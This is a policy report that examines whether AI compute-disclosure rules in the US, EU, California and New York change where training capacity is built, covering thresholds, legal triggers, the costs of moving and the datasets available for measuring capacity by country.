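# Whether AI Compute-Disclosure Rules Change Where Training Capacity Is Located

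## What compute-disclosure rules require

A compute-disclosure rule is a legal duty to report large-scale AI computing to a government or to the public. The report may cover the training of one model, a large group of linked computers, or the specialised chips inside them. The United States government introduced such a duty in October 2023, and the European Union, California and New York have since written rules of their own. A reporting duty could lead the companies it covers to build their computers elsewhere, make them smaller or hide them, so a government that wants a clearer view of AI development has good reason to ask whether its rule has these effects.

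### Training runs, FLOP and clusters

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds data to the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. One complete training process is called a training run. Developers usually begin with pre-training, a long run on a large, varied set of text or images, and follow it with shorter stages such as fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of a particular task.

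The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two numbers. FLOP is easily confused with FLOPS, which means FLOP per second and measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so operations per second would be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, executes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations, the figure in the American rules, would occupy about 10,000 of these chips for a year. Chips run below their rated speed in practice, so the true number would be higher.

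To train a large model, engineers connect thousands of chips with fast links so that they work as one machine, called a cluster. A data centre is the building that houses one or more clusters, along with their power supply and cooling. Many data centres have nothing to do with AI, and a cluster used to train a model may later be used to answer users' questions. Training capacity therefore means the AI chips at a site that could train a model, whether or not they are currently doing so.

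Regulators sort models by the amount of computing used to train them, or compute, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. They would rather sort models by how dangerous they are, but nobody can measure that before a model exists. Compute also loosely tracks ability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as compute, data and parameters grow together, a pattern described by scaling laws. Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate and that an outsider, such as the cloud company renting out the chips, can check it. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms, because only rich organisations can afford to cross it. The European Commission estimates that a run at its own threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

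Training compute is a crude proxy for capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms for language models have had the same effect as doubling the compute budget roughly every nine months, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a more capable model each year. Heim and Koessler report that training runs have grown about fourfold a year, a rate at which the largest would go from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 20 months. A fixed threshold that covered almost no developers when legislators drafted it can therefore soon cover a whole tier of the industry.

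### The main rules and where they stand

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 and the Commerce Department's proposal | US companies and persons, including companies' foreign branches | Current and planned training runs; large clusters | Bureau of Industry and Security | 10^26 operations for a run; 10^20 operations per second for a cluster | Order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025; proposal of September 2024 not final at that point |
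| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Notice that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold | European Commission | 10^25 FLOP | Applies since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Model reports, safety frameworks, incidents, risk summaries | The public; Office of Emergency Services | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
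| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California, plus a statement of identity and ownership | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration already open |

The US federal rule came closest to a register of computing capacity. President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of the most powerful models. It also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security first sent a mandatory survey, on 26 January 2024, to companies it had identified as likely developers. Its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would have made the survey quarterly.

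Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau by a fixed date each quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or planning either within six months. Only clusters with internal links faster than 300 gigabits per second would count. The bureau would reply with questions about the training, the security of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters before it could stop writing. The order required companies to report a cluster's location, but the proposed regulation did not list location among the topics for the bureau's questions, though the list was open-ended.

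The bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated their combined paperwork at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The answers would have stayed confidential under the Defense Production Act, the statute behind the survey. President Trump revoked the order on which the bureau had based its proposal when he took office in January 2025. The Defense Production Act remains in force, and a later administration could use it again. For a study of effects, the relevant dates are those of the order and the survey. The September 2024 proposal could have affected companies only through their expectations.

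The European Union's disclosure duty is in force. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a page with the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, still has the original threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model trained with more compute than that is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and is therefore classed as a model with "systemic risk", unless its provider shows otherwise. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it, so the notice can be due well before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is an exception. If the provider fails to notify the Commission and the Commission finds out, it can designate the model itself. The Commission must also keep a public list of the models in the class.

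The Act covers only models that providers place on the EU market, wherever the computers are, according to the IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Releasing a model openly does not remove the duty to notify, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The classification rule has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. On that date, its AI Office gained the power to request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and fine providers, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. A study of the European rule could therefore start from either date, and the later one may be when companies began to take the duty seriously.

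The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations. Before or when releasing such a model, the developer must publish its website address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. Although the law uses compute to decide who must report, the required list does not include the number of operations or the place of training. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to that office within 15 days. They may redact trade secrets from what they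 publish.

New York adopted most of these rules. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same short list of required contents for model reports, but it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It covers models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state, so a developer with no computers in New York is still covered if New Yorkers use its model. Large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves, their owners and a contact. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and the duties begin on 1 January 2027.

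Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Summaries written between those dates, such as Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, describe a threshold of $100 million in computing costs that the final text dropped. A researcher who used that threshold would misclassify some developers.

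Both state laws face a federal challenge. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws that obstruct a light national standard. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the order does not override any state law by itself; that would take further agency action or a court ruling. Illinois also has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

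### Runs, clusters and chips

These rules apply to different things, which affects what a regulator can learn about location. Article 52 and the two state laws all apply to training runs. A report on a training run can reveal how much computing a developer used and when, but the run is not tied to a fixed location, since a developer can rent the chips, spread the work over several sites or move the finished model anywhere in the world.

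A cluster is a physical object in a particular place, so a report on it is much closer to a measure of training capacity. Heim and Koessler treat cluster thresholds as a separate kind of rule for this reason: they concern the mere possession of equipment, which the owner may use to train models or to run them for customers. Executive Order 14110 was the only one of the four rules to require a cluster's location, and it is no longer in force. (The EU does make data-centre operators report on energy, under a separate law.)

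The order's two thresholds also covered different companies. A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would, at full rated speed, complete a run of 10^26 operations in under 12 days. A cluster a tenth as powerful would need about four months, which is still a practical length for a run. Its owner would have had to report the run but not the cluster or its location.

Chips are the smallest and most mobile unit that a disclosure rule can cover. A duty to report chip holdings can apply before chips are assembled into a cluster, and can continue to apply as they are sold or moved across borders. None of the four rules imposes such a duty, though a US rule of November 2026 deals with chips. Malaysia also plans its own disclosure law.

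The rules also differ in which operations they count. The EU includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California and New York include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes the developer makes. The Commerce proposal covered "any AI model training run" above its threshold but left unclear whether successive runs on one model would add up. Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training, because later stages usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the cases they knew. Those figures date from 2024, and reinforcement learning has since taken a larger share of training, so the counting method can now determine whether a model exceeds a threshold.

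### Reporting, permission and safety duties

A disclosure rule lets a developer proceed once it has filed its report. A licensing rule makes the developer wait for an authority's approval. A safety duty requires the developer to take measures on the model itself, such as testing it or protecting it from theft. A company might accept a disclosure rule but relocate to avoid a licensing rule or a safety duty, so it would be a mistake to attribute relocation to disclosure when one of the other requirements caused it.

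The Commerce proposal was close to pure disclosure. Companies would have had to answer questions about security and testing, but not meet any standard. Europe's rules combine notice with further duties. The provider of a model in the systemic-risk class must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against intruders. A developer that keeps a run just under 10^25 FLOP is probably doing so more to avoid these duties than to avoid the two-week notice. California's law also combines disclosure with binding duties, since large developers write their own safety frameworks but must then comply with them.

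New York comes closest to requiring a licence. Section 1428 of the RAISE Act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the supervising office's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The section has no step at which the office approves or rejects a model, so a developer that files accurately and pays may carry on. The penalties are higher for failing to publish required documents or report incidents, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

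### Moving, shrinking and keeping quiet

Owners who dislike a disclosure rule can change where their computing is located, how large it is or how open they are about it. Changing location might have worked under the Commerce proposal, which covered organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, but did not mention subsidiaries formed under foreign law. A company planning a cluster in Ohio might have avoided reporting it by having a new subsidiary in another country build and own it there. Using a branch office in that country would not have avoided the report. The move would be displacement if the rule caused the capacity to be built in one place instead of another and the world's total capacity stayed the same.

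If a developer cuts a planned training run from 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to 9.5 × 10^24, the model gets about 14% less training compute and Europe's automatic presumption no longer applies to it, although the Commission can still designate it based on its capabilities. The developer's cluster stays the same size. A smaller run is therefore weak evidence of smaller capacity, and determining whether a rule has reduced capacity requires looking at the chips.

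Both of those cases are invented for illustration. There is a real case for openness, though it concerns training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined its informal talks. This is non-reporting, which means failing to file for any reason, and some of the companies may not have known about the duty. A missing document does not prove the more serious charge of concealment, which means deliberately withholding or falsifying information.

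No known study directly estimates the effect of an AI compute-disclosure rule on where training capacity is located. Heim and Koessler called the literature on compute thresholds relatively scarce in 2024, and their own paper discusses what thresholds are useful for but has no data on how companies reacted. There is also little evidence to study. The US federal disclosure requirement lasted about 15 months and affected at most a handful of companies, whose survey answers are confidential. The EU has been able to enforce its notification requirement for only four months, California's law is 11 months old, and New York's has not yet taken effect. A large data centre takes longer than most of these periods to plan and build, so even a strong effect on location might not be visible yet.

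## Who has a reason to move, shrink or hide a training run

A developer gains from moving a training run only if the move takes it outside the disclosure rule. Whether it does depends on the rule's legal trigger, which is the connection that makes someone subject to the rule. The table sorts the AI rules by trigger and lists the responses that could help a company avoid reporting.

| Trigger | AI rules that use it | Does moving the computers help? | What could help |
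|---|---|---|---|
| Place of sale or use | EU AI Act; New York RAISE Act; in practice, California SB 53 | No | Keeping the model out of that market |
| Developer's legal home | Executive Order 14110 and the Commerce proposal | Not by itself | Owning the computers through a foreign subsidiary |
| Cloud company's legal home | The order's duty to report foreign customers | Only with a change of provider | Renting from a non-American company |
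| Computer's site | None of the four main rules | Yes | Building across the border |
| Chip's origin | Proposed chip registries | No | Using chips outside the registry |

### How the triggers work

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes Recital 22 of the EU AI Act, which explains that, partly to prevent circumvention, the Act also covers providers in other countries if they intend people in the Union to use their systems' output. A developer that moved its cluster from Frankfurt to Texas would therefore still have to notify the Commission. It could avoid this duty by keeping the model out of Europe or training it with less than 10^25 FLOP. Any effect of this rule should show up in the dates of European product launches and the sizes of training runs. A fall in European data-centre construction would probably have another cause.

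California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, without mentioning where. In practice, the law applies to companies under the state's authority, mainly because they do business there. New York's law covers models developed or used in the state, so a developer would have to keep both its work and its product out of New York to avoid the law.

Coverage under the Commerce proposal depended on legal identity. The proposal covered organisations formed under US law, American citizens, permanent residents and any individual in the United States. Read literally, it did not cover a foreign company that owned a cluster in Ohio, because the wording about being located in the country applied only to individuals. An American parent might have avoided the rule by transferring an Ohio cluster to a foreign subsidiary without moving the chips, although the bureau could have replied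 that the parent still possessed them. The easiest way to avoid the rule was to change ownership on paper, which would not show up in a count of chips by country.

A trigger based on nationality can cover many data centres abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Veld and Baker (2025) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. Their initial estimate, from public data, is that American companies operate 48% of these projects by investment value, which they use as a proxy for computing capacity. The 48% figure probably overstates the reach of the Commerce proposal, since American companies may run some of these sites through local subsidiaries.

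Under Executive Order 14110, American cloud providers were also to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used their computers to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). The department's proposed rules would have required both the providers and their foreign resellers to check customers. A German developer renting chips in Virginia would have had nothing to report itself, but it could have avoided these rules by moving its training to a European provider.

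No AI disclosure rule yet tracks chips when they change owners. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes a registry to which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer. An owner who moved registered chips to another country would still appear in it. To avoid being registered, an owner would need smuggled chips or chips from a supply chain the registry didn't cover.

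### Shrinking and hiding

Developers can avoid any of these triggers by training a smaller model, but this is practical only for those near the threshold. A company planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would have to cut the run's compute by 90% to get under Europe's threshold, and the resulting model could hardly compete with others of its generation.

The cost of hiding a run depends on who owns the chips. A cloud customer could disguise training by using unusual number formats or deliberately inefficient algorithms, but Heim and colleagues point out that a better disguise wastes more computing. Wasting 10% of a $100 million run would cost $10 million. Splitting the run among several cloud companies is also difficult, because each new generation of models has usually needed about ten times the compute of the last. If a threshold lies just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten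 providers to keep each share of the next model's training below it.

A developer with its own data centre can hide a training run more easily, because no outside company sees the work. Heim and colleagues warn that when the developer and the compute provider are the same firm or close partners, they have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. The largest developers often have such arrangements, so the companies with the most to report may also find it easiest to conceal a run.

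### The cost of reporting and the cost of moving

A company that could avoid the reporting rule by moving a training run has a reason to do so only if moving costs less than reporting. The paperwork would take a total of 5,000 hours a year, as estimated in the Federal Register. If lawyers and engineers cost $200 an hour, that comes to $1 million a year, or about $67,000 for each of 15 companies.

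Delay costs far more than paperwork. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide to how that research group studies data centres, uses a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the power that reaches the computing equipment. Servers and networks account for $26 billion, and land, buildings and utility works for the other $12 billion. If moving a one-gigawatt project delays it by a month and its capital costs 10% a year, the delay costs $38 billion × 0.10 ÷ 12, or about $317 million. At that rate, nine minutes of delay costs as much as one company's paperwork for a year.

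This rough figure could be too high or too low. It applies if the owner has already paid for everything. If the delay comes before the owner buys the servers, at most $12 billion is tied up and the month costs about $100 million. But the figure excludes the revenue and competitive position that a developer loses while it waits.

Abandoning a finished site would cost much more, because the owner can ship the servers but not the building. The owner could lease the building to another AI company, but that company might install as many chips as before, and the rule would then have little effect on the amount of capacity there.

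A disclosure rule is most likely to affect location before construction starts. Choosing a different site at that stage may cause no delay, so the developer can simply compare prices. But a site that costs 1% more to build and equip adds $380 million per gigawatt. Costs vary with local wages and tax breaks, according to Epoch AI, and power supply also matters. The paperwork could therefore change the decision only between sites that were otherwise almost identical.

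Companies that rent computing power can move more cheaply than those that own it. Sastry and colleagues put the price of 10^26 operations from a cloud company at $100 million or more in 2024. Even for renters, a 0.1% price difference between two countries comes to at least $100,000, which is more than the annual cost of paperwork for one company.

### What a report may lead to

The paperwork costs too little to explain a move, so a company that moved because of a disclosure rule would have to fear what could happen after it reported, such as a leak. Sastry and colleagues note that AI companies increasingly keep their training compute secret, since a rival could use the figure to work out how much it must invest to catch up. Cloud companies are similarly guarded about the location and capacity of their large data centres. A regulator that collected all this information would be an attractive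 target for spies, and its staff might later work for a competitor.

The Commerce proposal offered some protection by keeping answers confidential unless the President decided that withholding them would harm national defence, but a legal bar on publication does not prevent theft. The bureau called the information extremely sensitive and asked the public how to store it.

Companies may also expect, with some reason, that reporting will lead to stricter rules. Heim and colleagues describe the order's reporting duties as the groundwork for a fuller system of oversight, in which cloud companies would check what developers report and, if the government told them to, stop a training run that exceeded its approved size. The third worry is liability. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute reports could help the authorities find out who was responsible after an AI system caused harm.

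A simple inequality shows how large these fears must be. Let R be the cost of the paperwork over the life of a site, E the expected loss from everything the reports may lead to, a the share of both that moving would avoid, and M the cost of moving. Moving pays when

a × (R + E) > M.

For a one-gigawatt site and a month's delay, M is $317 million and R is too small to matter. If moving avoided the whole loss (a = 1), E would have to exceed about $317 million. Trouble would have to cost the company $3.2 billion if it saw a 10% chance of it, or $32 billion at a 1% chance. If the losses came every year for five years, they would have to average about $84 million a year, using the same 10% discount rate.

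A delay would cost smaller owners less, so a smaller benefit could justify it. About 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach the order's cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second. They need roughly 70 megawatts, so a month's delay would cost about $22 million.

A leaked compute total seems unlikely to be worth billions, because a rival would learn from it how much to spend but little about how to build the model. An order to stop training is a more serious risk. Stopping a one-gigawatt site for a month would cost $317 million, the same as delaying it for a month. To accept a month's delay to avoid reporting, the owner would have to believe that reporting made a month-long stoppage almost certain, or that it created a 10% chance of one lasting ten months. Only the extra risk from reporting counts, because a government could halt large training runs without first collecting reports.

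The share a of the loss that a developer avoids matters as much as the size of the loss. It is zero when a European developer moves its computers to Texas but keeps selling its model in Europe, so no expected loss would justify that move. It may also be small for liability, because people harmed by a model can often sue where the harm occurred.

In purely financial terms, a company that disliked a disclosure rule would do better to stay put and not report. New York's fine of $1,000 a day for not filing comes to $365,000 a year, about as much as 50 minutes of delay at a one-gigawatt site. (The state's ban on operating frontier models without a current statement is a much stronger reason to comply.)

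### The regulatory flight argument

Heim and colleagues use the term "regulatory flight" for the risk that companies will leave a country that regulates computing when others do not. Large cloud companies have data centres in many countries, and customers use them remotely, so a customer could send its training work abroad without moving its business. Some governments might encourage this, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low corporate taxes. Malicious customers would have an especially strong reason to leave. The regulating country would then lose trade and could no longer monitor the projects it most wanted to watch.

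The argument is plausible for customers who rent computing power, but it concerns more than disclosure. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies verify their customers' activities and cut some of them off, which would give a customer much more reason to leave than a quarterly disclosure email does. As remedies, they suggest common international standards or a "club" of countries that would sell advanced chips only to places with adequate oversight. They do not estimate how many companies would leave, but they call for research on how far businesses would go to avoid oversight.

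Sastry and colleagues list regulatory flight as an open research question and suggest that customers may prefer the cloud companies least able to monitor them. Their main example, however, is the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China, which encourages a supply chain without American parts. A buyer who cannot get chips has a much stronger motive to look for alternatives than one who has to report them. Lennart Heim, Janet Egan and Robert Trager worked on both papers, so the agreement between the papers is not independent confirmation.

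### Warnings from industry, and the replies

AI companies and their allies have often warned that regulation will drive development away. The best-known warnings concerned SB 1047, a 2024 California bill with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The bill went well beyond disclosure. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, which sponsored it, developers would have to test their models before release and protect them against intruders, and the state's Attorney General could hold them to account for severe harm.

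In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) predicted that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. It also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state. The letter did not say that anyone would move a training run, but Fortune (2024) presented it as a claim that "companies will leave California", which readers could take to include their computing hardware.

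In the same letter, OpenAI expressed support for Executive Order 14110, which at the time required companies to report large training runs and clusters. Public support is easy to express, and OpenAI described the order as including voluntary commitments. Still, that support is hard to reconcile with the idea that reporting requirements alone would drive OpenAI out of a country.

Other opponents predicted a loss of firms or investment. An analysis by Encina Advisors concluded that substantial parts of California's AI-related industries would close or leave, mainly because of uncertainty about liability, according to *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024), a summary published by the California Chamber of Commerce, which led the coalition against the bill. The venture capital firm a16z warned of a chilling effect on AI investment and expansion,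 Fortune (2024) reported. Neither prediction was specifically about where models are trained, and a firm can train its models in Texas while keeping its office in San Francisco.

The bill's defenders pointed out that SB 1047 applied to anybody doing business in California, which made an exodus unlikely, according to The Nation (2024). This is a good answer to the claim that companies would move their offices or computers, since neither move would have freed them from the law. It does not answer Lofgren's point about product launches, because withholding a model from California was one of the few ways a company might have avoided the law. Wiener also replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

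Nobody can check these predictions against events because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as Wiener's office recorded in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Its successor, SB 53, is milder, so the warnings about SB 1047 could have been right even if no company leaves because of SB 53.

The United Kingdom provides a case that really is about training sites. Its copyright law applies where the copying takes place, and training a model usually involves copying text or images. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the UK government said that leading developers did not train their models in the country and went to places with clearer or more permissive rules. The think tank Onward adds that even Stability AI, a London company, has said that all its training takes place abroad. (A developer that might face copyright claims in Britain has a legal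 reason to say so.)

Office locations have not followed the same pattern. According to the law firm CMS (2026), OpenAI chose London for its largest research hub outside the United States and cited the UK's talent. A study that tracked training by office location would have counted this as a gain in training for the UK.

The British case fits the prediction for a site-based trigger, but it is weak evidence about disclosure because copyright law can make unlicensed training unlawful, which is a much heavier burden than a report. The UK government has also become more cautious. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it still expects permissive copyright law to attract model development, but it says that other factors matter, that the evidence on copyright's effects is limited and uncertain, and that it is unsure how much investment a change in the law would bring.

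During the British debate, OpenAI said in its consultation response that investment in AI infrastructure was possible only where laws clearly supported research and development. In another submission, it said that companies make "strategic decisions on where to train models". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes that passage, disputes the view that safety oversight slows AI development prohibitively and calls the supposed "wild west" of Chinese AI largely a myth. If the paper is right about China, a company fleeing regulation may have fewer places to go than the warnings imply.

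Some British complaints were about disclosure itself, but of training data rather than compute. OpenAI objected that developers would have to reveal their most sensitive training details. Google warned that "excessive transparency requirements" could hinder AI development and make the UK less competitive, according to the news site Tech Monitor. The same article reported the Tony Blair Institute's warning that companies might move development to more lenient places, but the institute was worried about a duty to buy licences for British content rather than disclosure.

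## Defining and measuring the location of training capacity

To tell whether companies have moved their training capacity, a researcher needs counts of computing capacity in each place at two or more dates. No complete count exists, and the partial ones differ, often because they include different things. Choosing what to count before looking at any results is safest, because a researcher who chooses afterwards can usually find a measure that shows the expected effect.

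### Choosing what to count

Suppose a Chinese developer rents chips in a Malaysian data centre from an American cloud company that owns them. A count by user assigns those chips to China, a count by owner assigns them to the United States, and a count by site assigns them to Malaysia. Only the count by site measures location. It is still worth recording the owner's legal identity separately, to detect when ownership passes to a foreign subsidiary but the chips don't move.

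A researcher can count either the chips already running or the sites under construction. The number of running chips responds slowly to a rule because sites take time to build. At Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, builders began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. If a rule changed a company's plans, construction would therefore change more than a year before the number of running chips did. Once the lost sites would have opened, though, the shortfall in running chips would grow quickly. World AI capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A country growing at that rate from 1 million H100-equivalents would add 2.3 million in a year. If a rule cut those additions by 20%, the country would finish the year with 14% less capacity than it would otherwise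 have had.

Announced plans are the earliest but least reliable signal, and they should never be counted together with working chips. TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* lists 39.7 million H100-equivalents for the United States, more than twice the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the whole world. This is probably because the ranking includes unbuilt clusters.

A country's share of world capacity can fall while its capacity grows. The figures in this table are invented, in millions of H100-equivalents.

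| Case | Country A | Rest of world | World | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 6 | 10 | 40% |
| Two years later, no rule | 6 | 14 | 20 | 30% |
| Two years later, rule moves 1 million abroad | 5 | 15 | 20 | 25% |
| Two years later, rule cancels 1 million | 5 | 14 | 19 | 26% |

Without a disclosure rule, country A's training capacity grows by half, but its share of the world total still falls by ten percentage points because other countries build faster. A falling share is therefore poor evidence that a rule has driven capacity abroad. Shares are also a poor way to tell whether owners moved capacity abroad or cancelled it, since A ends up with about a quarter of the world total in both cases. Absolute capacity does distinguish the two, because the rest of the world gains an extra million H100-equivalents if owners move the capacity and none if they cancel it.

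Because outsiders can't see what a chip is doing, training capacity has to include chips busy with other work. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing for research and training and the rest for serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Counting all the chips can hide a move. If a developer moved its training from Ireland to Texas and used the Irish chips to answer customers' questions, measured capacity would stay the same in both places.

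The best main outcome for studying location is the number of H100-equivalents operating at physical sites in each country or state. Construction under way can serve as an early signal.

### Runs spread over several sites

Another advantage of counting chips is that it works even when a training run uses several data centres, because each chip is counted where it is located. A researcher measuring where training took place has to divide such a run among the sites, at least when they are in different jurisdictions.

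When a training run is split across sites, the natural rule is to credit each site with the operations performed there. If a developer does 80% of a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in Ohio and 20% in Finland, Ohio gets 2.4 × 10^25 and Finland 0.6 × 10^25. Developers rarely publish the split, but chip-days can approximate it. A run that used 100,000 H100-equivalents in Ohio for 60 days and 50,000 in Finland for 30 days took 6 million chip-days in Ohio and 1.5 million in Finland. This gives the same 80/20 split, provided the chips at both sites ran at the same average utilization.

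When nobody knows how long each site took part in a training run, the fallback is to divide the compute equally among the countries involved. Dror Poleg, who charts training compute by country, does this for models associated with several countries, so that each model's compute counts only once. In the example, equal division would credit Finland with half the run instead of a fifth. A developer that added a small Finnish site to a large American one would seem to have moved half its training abroad. Reporting the range of plausible splits is more honest than picking one.

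### What the datasets can locate

Most of the public data come from Epoch AI, which keeps separate databases of chip sales, chip owners, chip users, AI models, data centres and clusters of GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip). Only the data-centre and GPU-cluster databases record where the equipment is.

The sales figures give a world total. To count the chips sold by Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI divides the company's reported revenue by estimated prices for each type of chip. This method gives 2.54 million Blackwell-generation chips shipped by October 2025, about 15% fewer than the 3 million Nvidia's chief executive disclosed. Sales figures are also a poor guide to where chips end up, because the first buyer may be a company that assembles servers, and some chips go on to places the seller did not intend. A September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's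 *Geopolitics of AI* found trade data consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

Epoch AI uses Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending to estimate how many of the world's AI chips each large company owns. It counts chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft or Oracle under the cloud company's name. Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that the project does not cover which countries the chips are in.

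The newer data on users assign rented chips to the developers that rent them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The median estimates for the five leading developers add up to about 6.1 million. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned around 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total. That implies a total of about 20 million, of which the five developers were using about 30%. A study limited to these developers would miss most of the chips and would not show where the ones it counted were located.

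The database of models includes estimates of training compute, which are useful for spotting runs kept just below a threshold, but its country labels are misleading for a study of location. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*, which draws on the database, assigns each system to the country of the main organisation behind it. Stability AI's models would count as British, although the company has said it trains them all abroad.

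Epoch AI's data-centre database is the best source for location. Its latest version covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. A site is a group of buildings that run AI chips, share an operator or hardware owner, and usually stand less than 10 km apart. The buildings may lack fast links between them, so one site can contain several clusters. The separate list of GPU clusters has more than 500 entries but covers only an estimated 10–20% of world cluster performance, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

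A second source on physical sites is *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* by Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), who needed locations to estimate emissions. They listed 9,946 data centres of all kinds but found direct public evidence of AI use at only 181. To identify others, they trained a statistical model on features such as power, cooling and equipment density. They left sites without evidence unresolved instead of classifying them as free of AI, which is sensible because operators rarely announce what their machines do. Borderline sites count only partly towards the totals, and the weights are not calibrated probabilities. National totals therefore depend on the model as well as on observed buildings.

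Cloud companies publicly list their data centres by region, and a customer has to choose a region when renting a chip. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) used the websites of six large American and Chinese providers to list every region and the Nvidia chips on offer there in October 2023. It found 187 regions, of which 101 offered GPUs, in 30 countries. The method is easy to carry out and repeat, and it shows which countries have any AI chips for rent. It leaves out companies' private clusters and Google's own chips. It also counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with tens of thousands, because providers keep the quantities secret.

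*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by the same researchers, later extended the census to nine providers with about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the new census counted 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries, and 24 of those countries had chips suitable for training. The rise from 101 to 132 cannot be attributed to growth alone, because the second census covered more companies.

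### From satellite images to chips

Epoch AI builds each entry in its data-centre database in several steps, and errors can enter at any of them.

Researchers learn of a project from company announcements, news, other databases or social media, and sometimes know only which county it is in. They then search satellite images for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Together, these features distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They identified an Amazon site in Madison County, Mississippi, by comparing its buildings with an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

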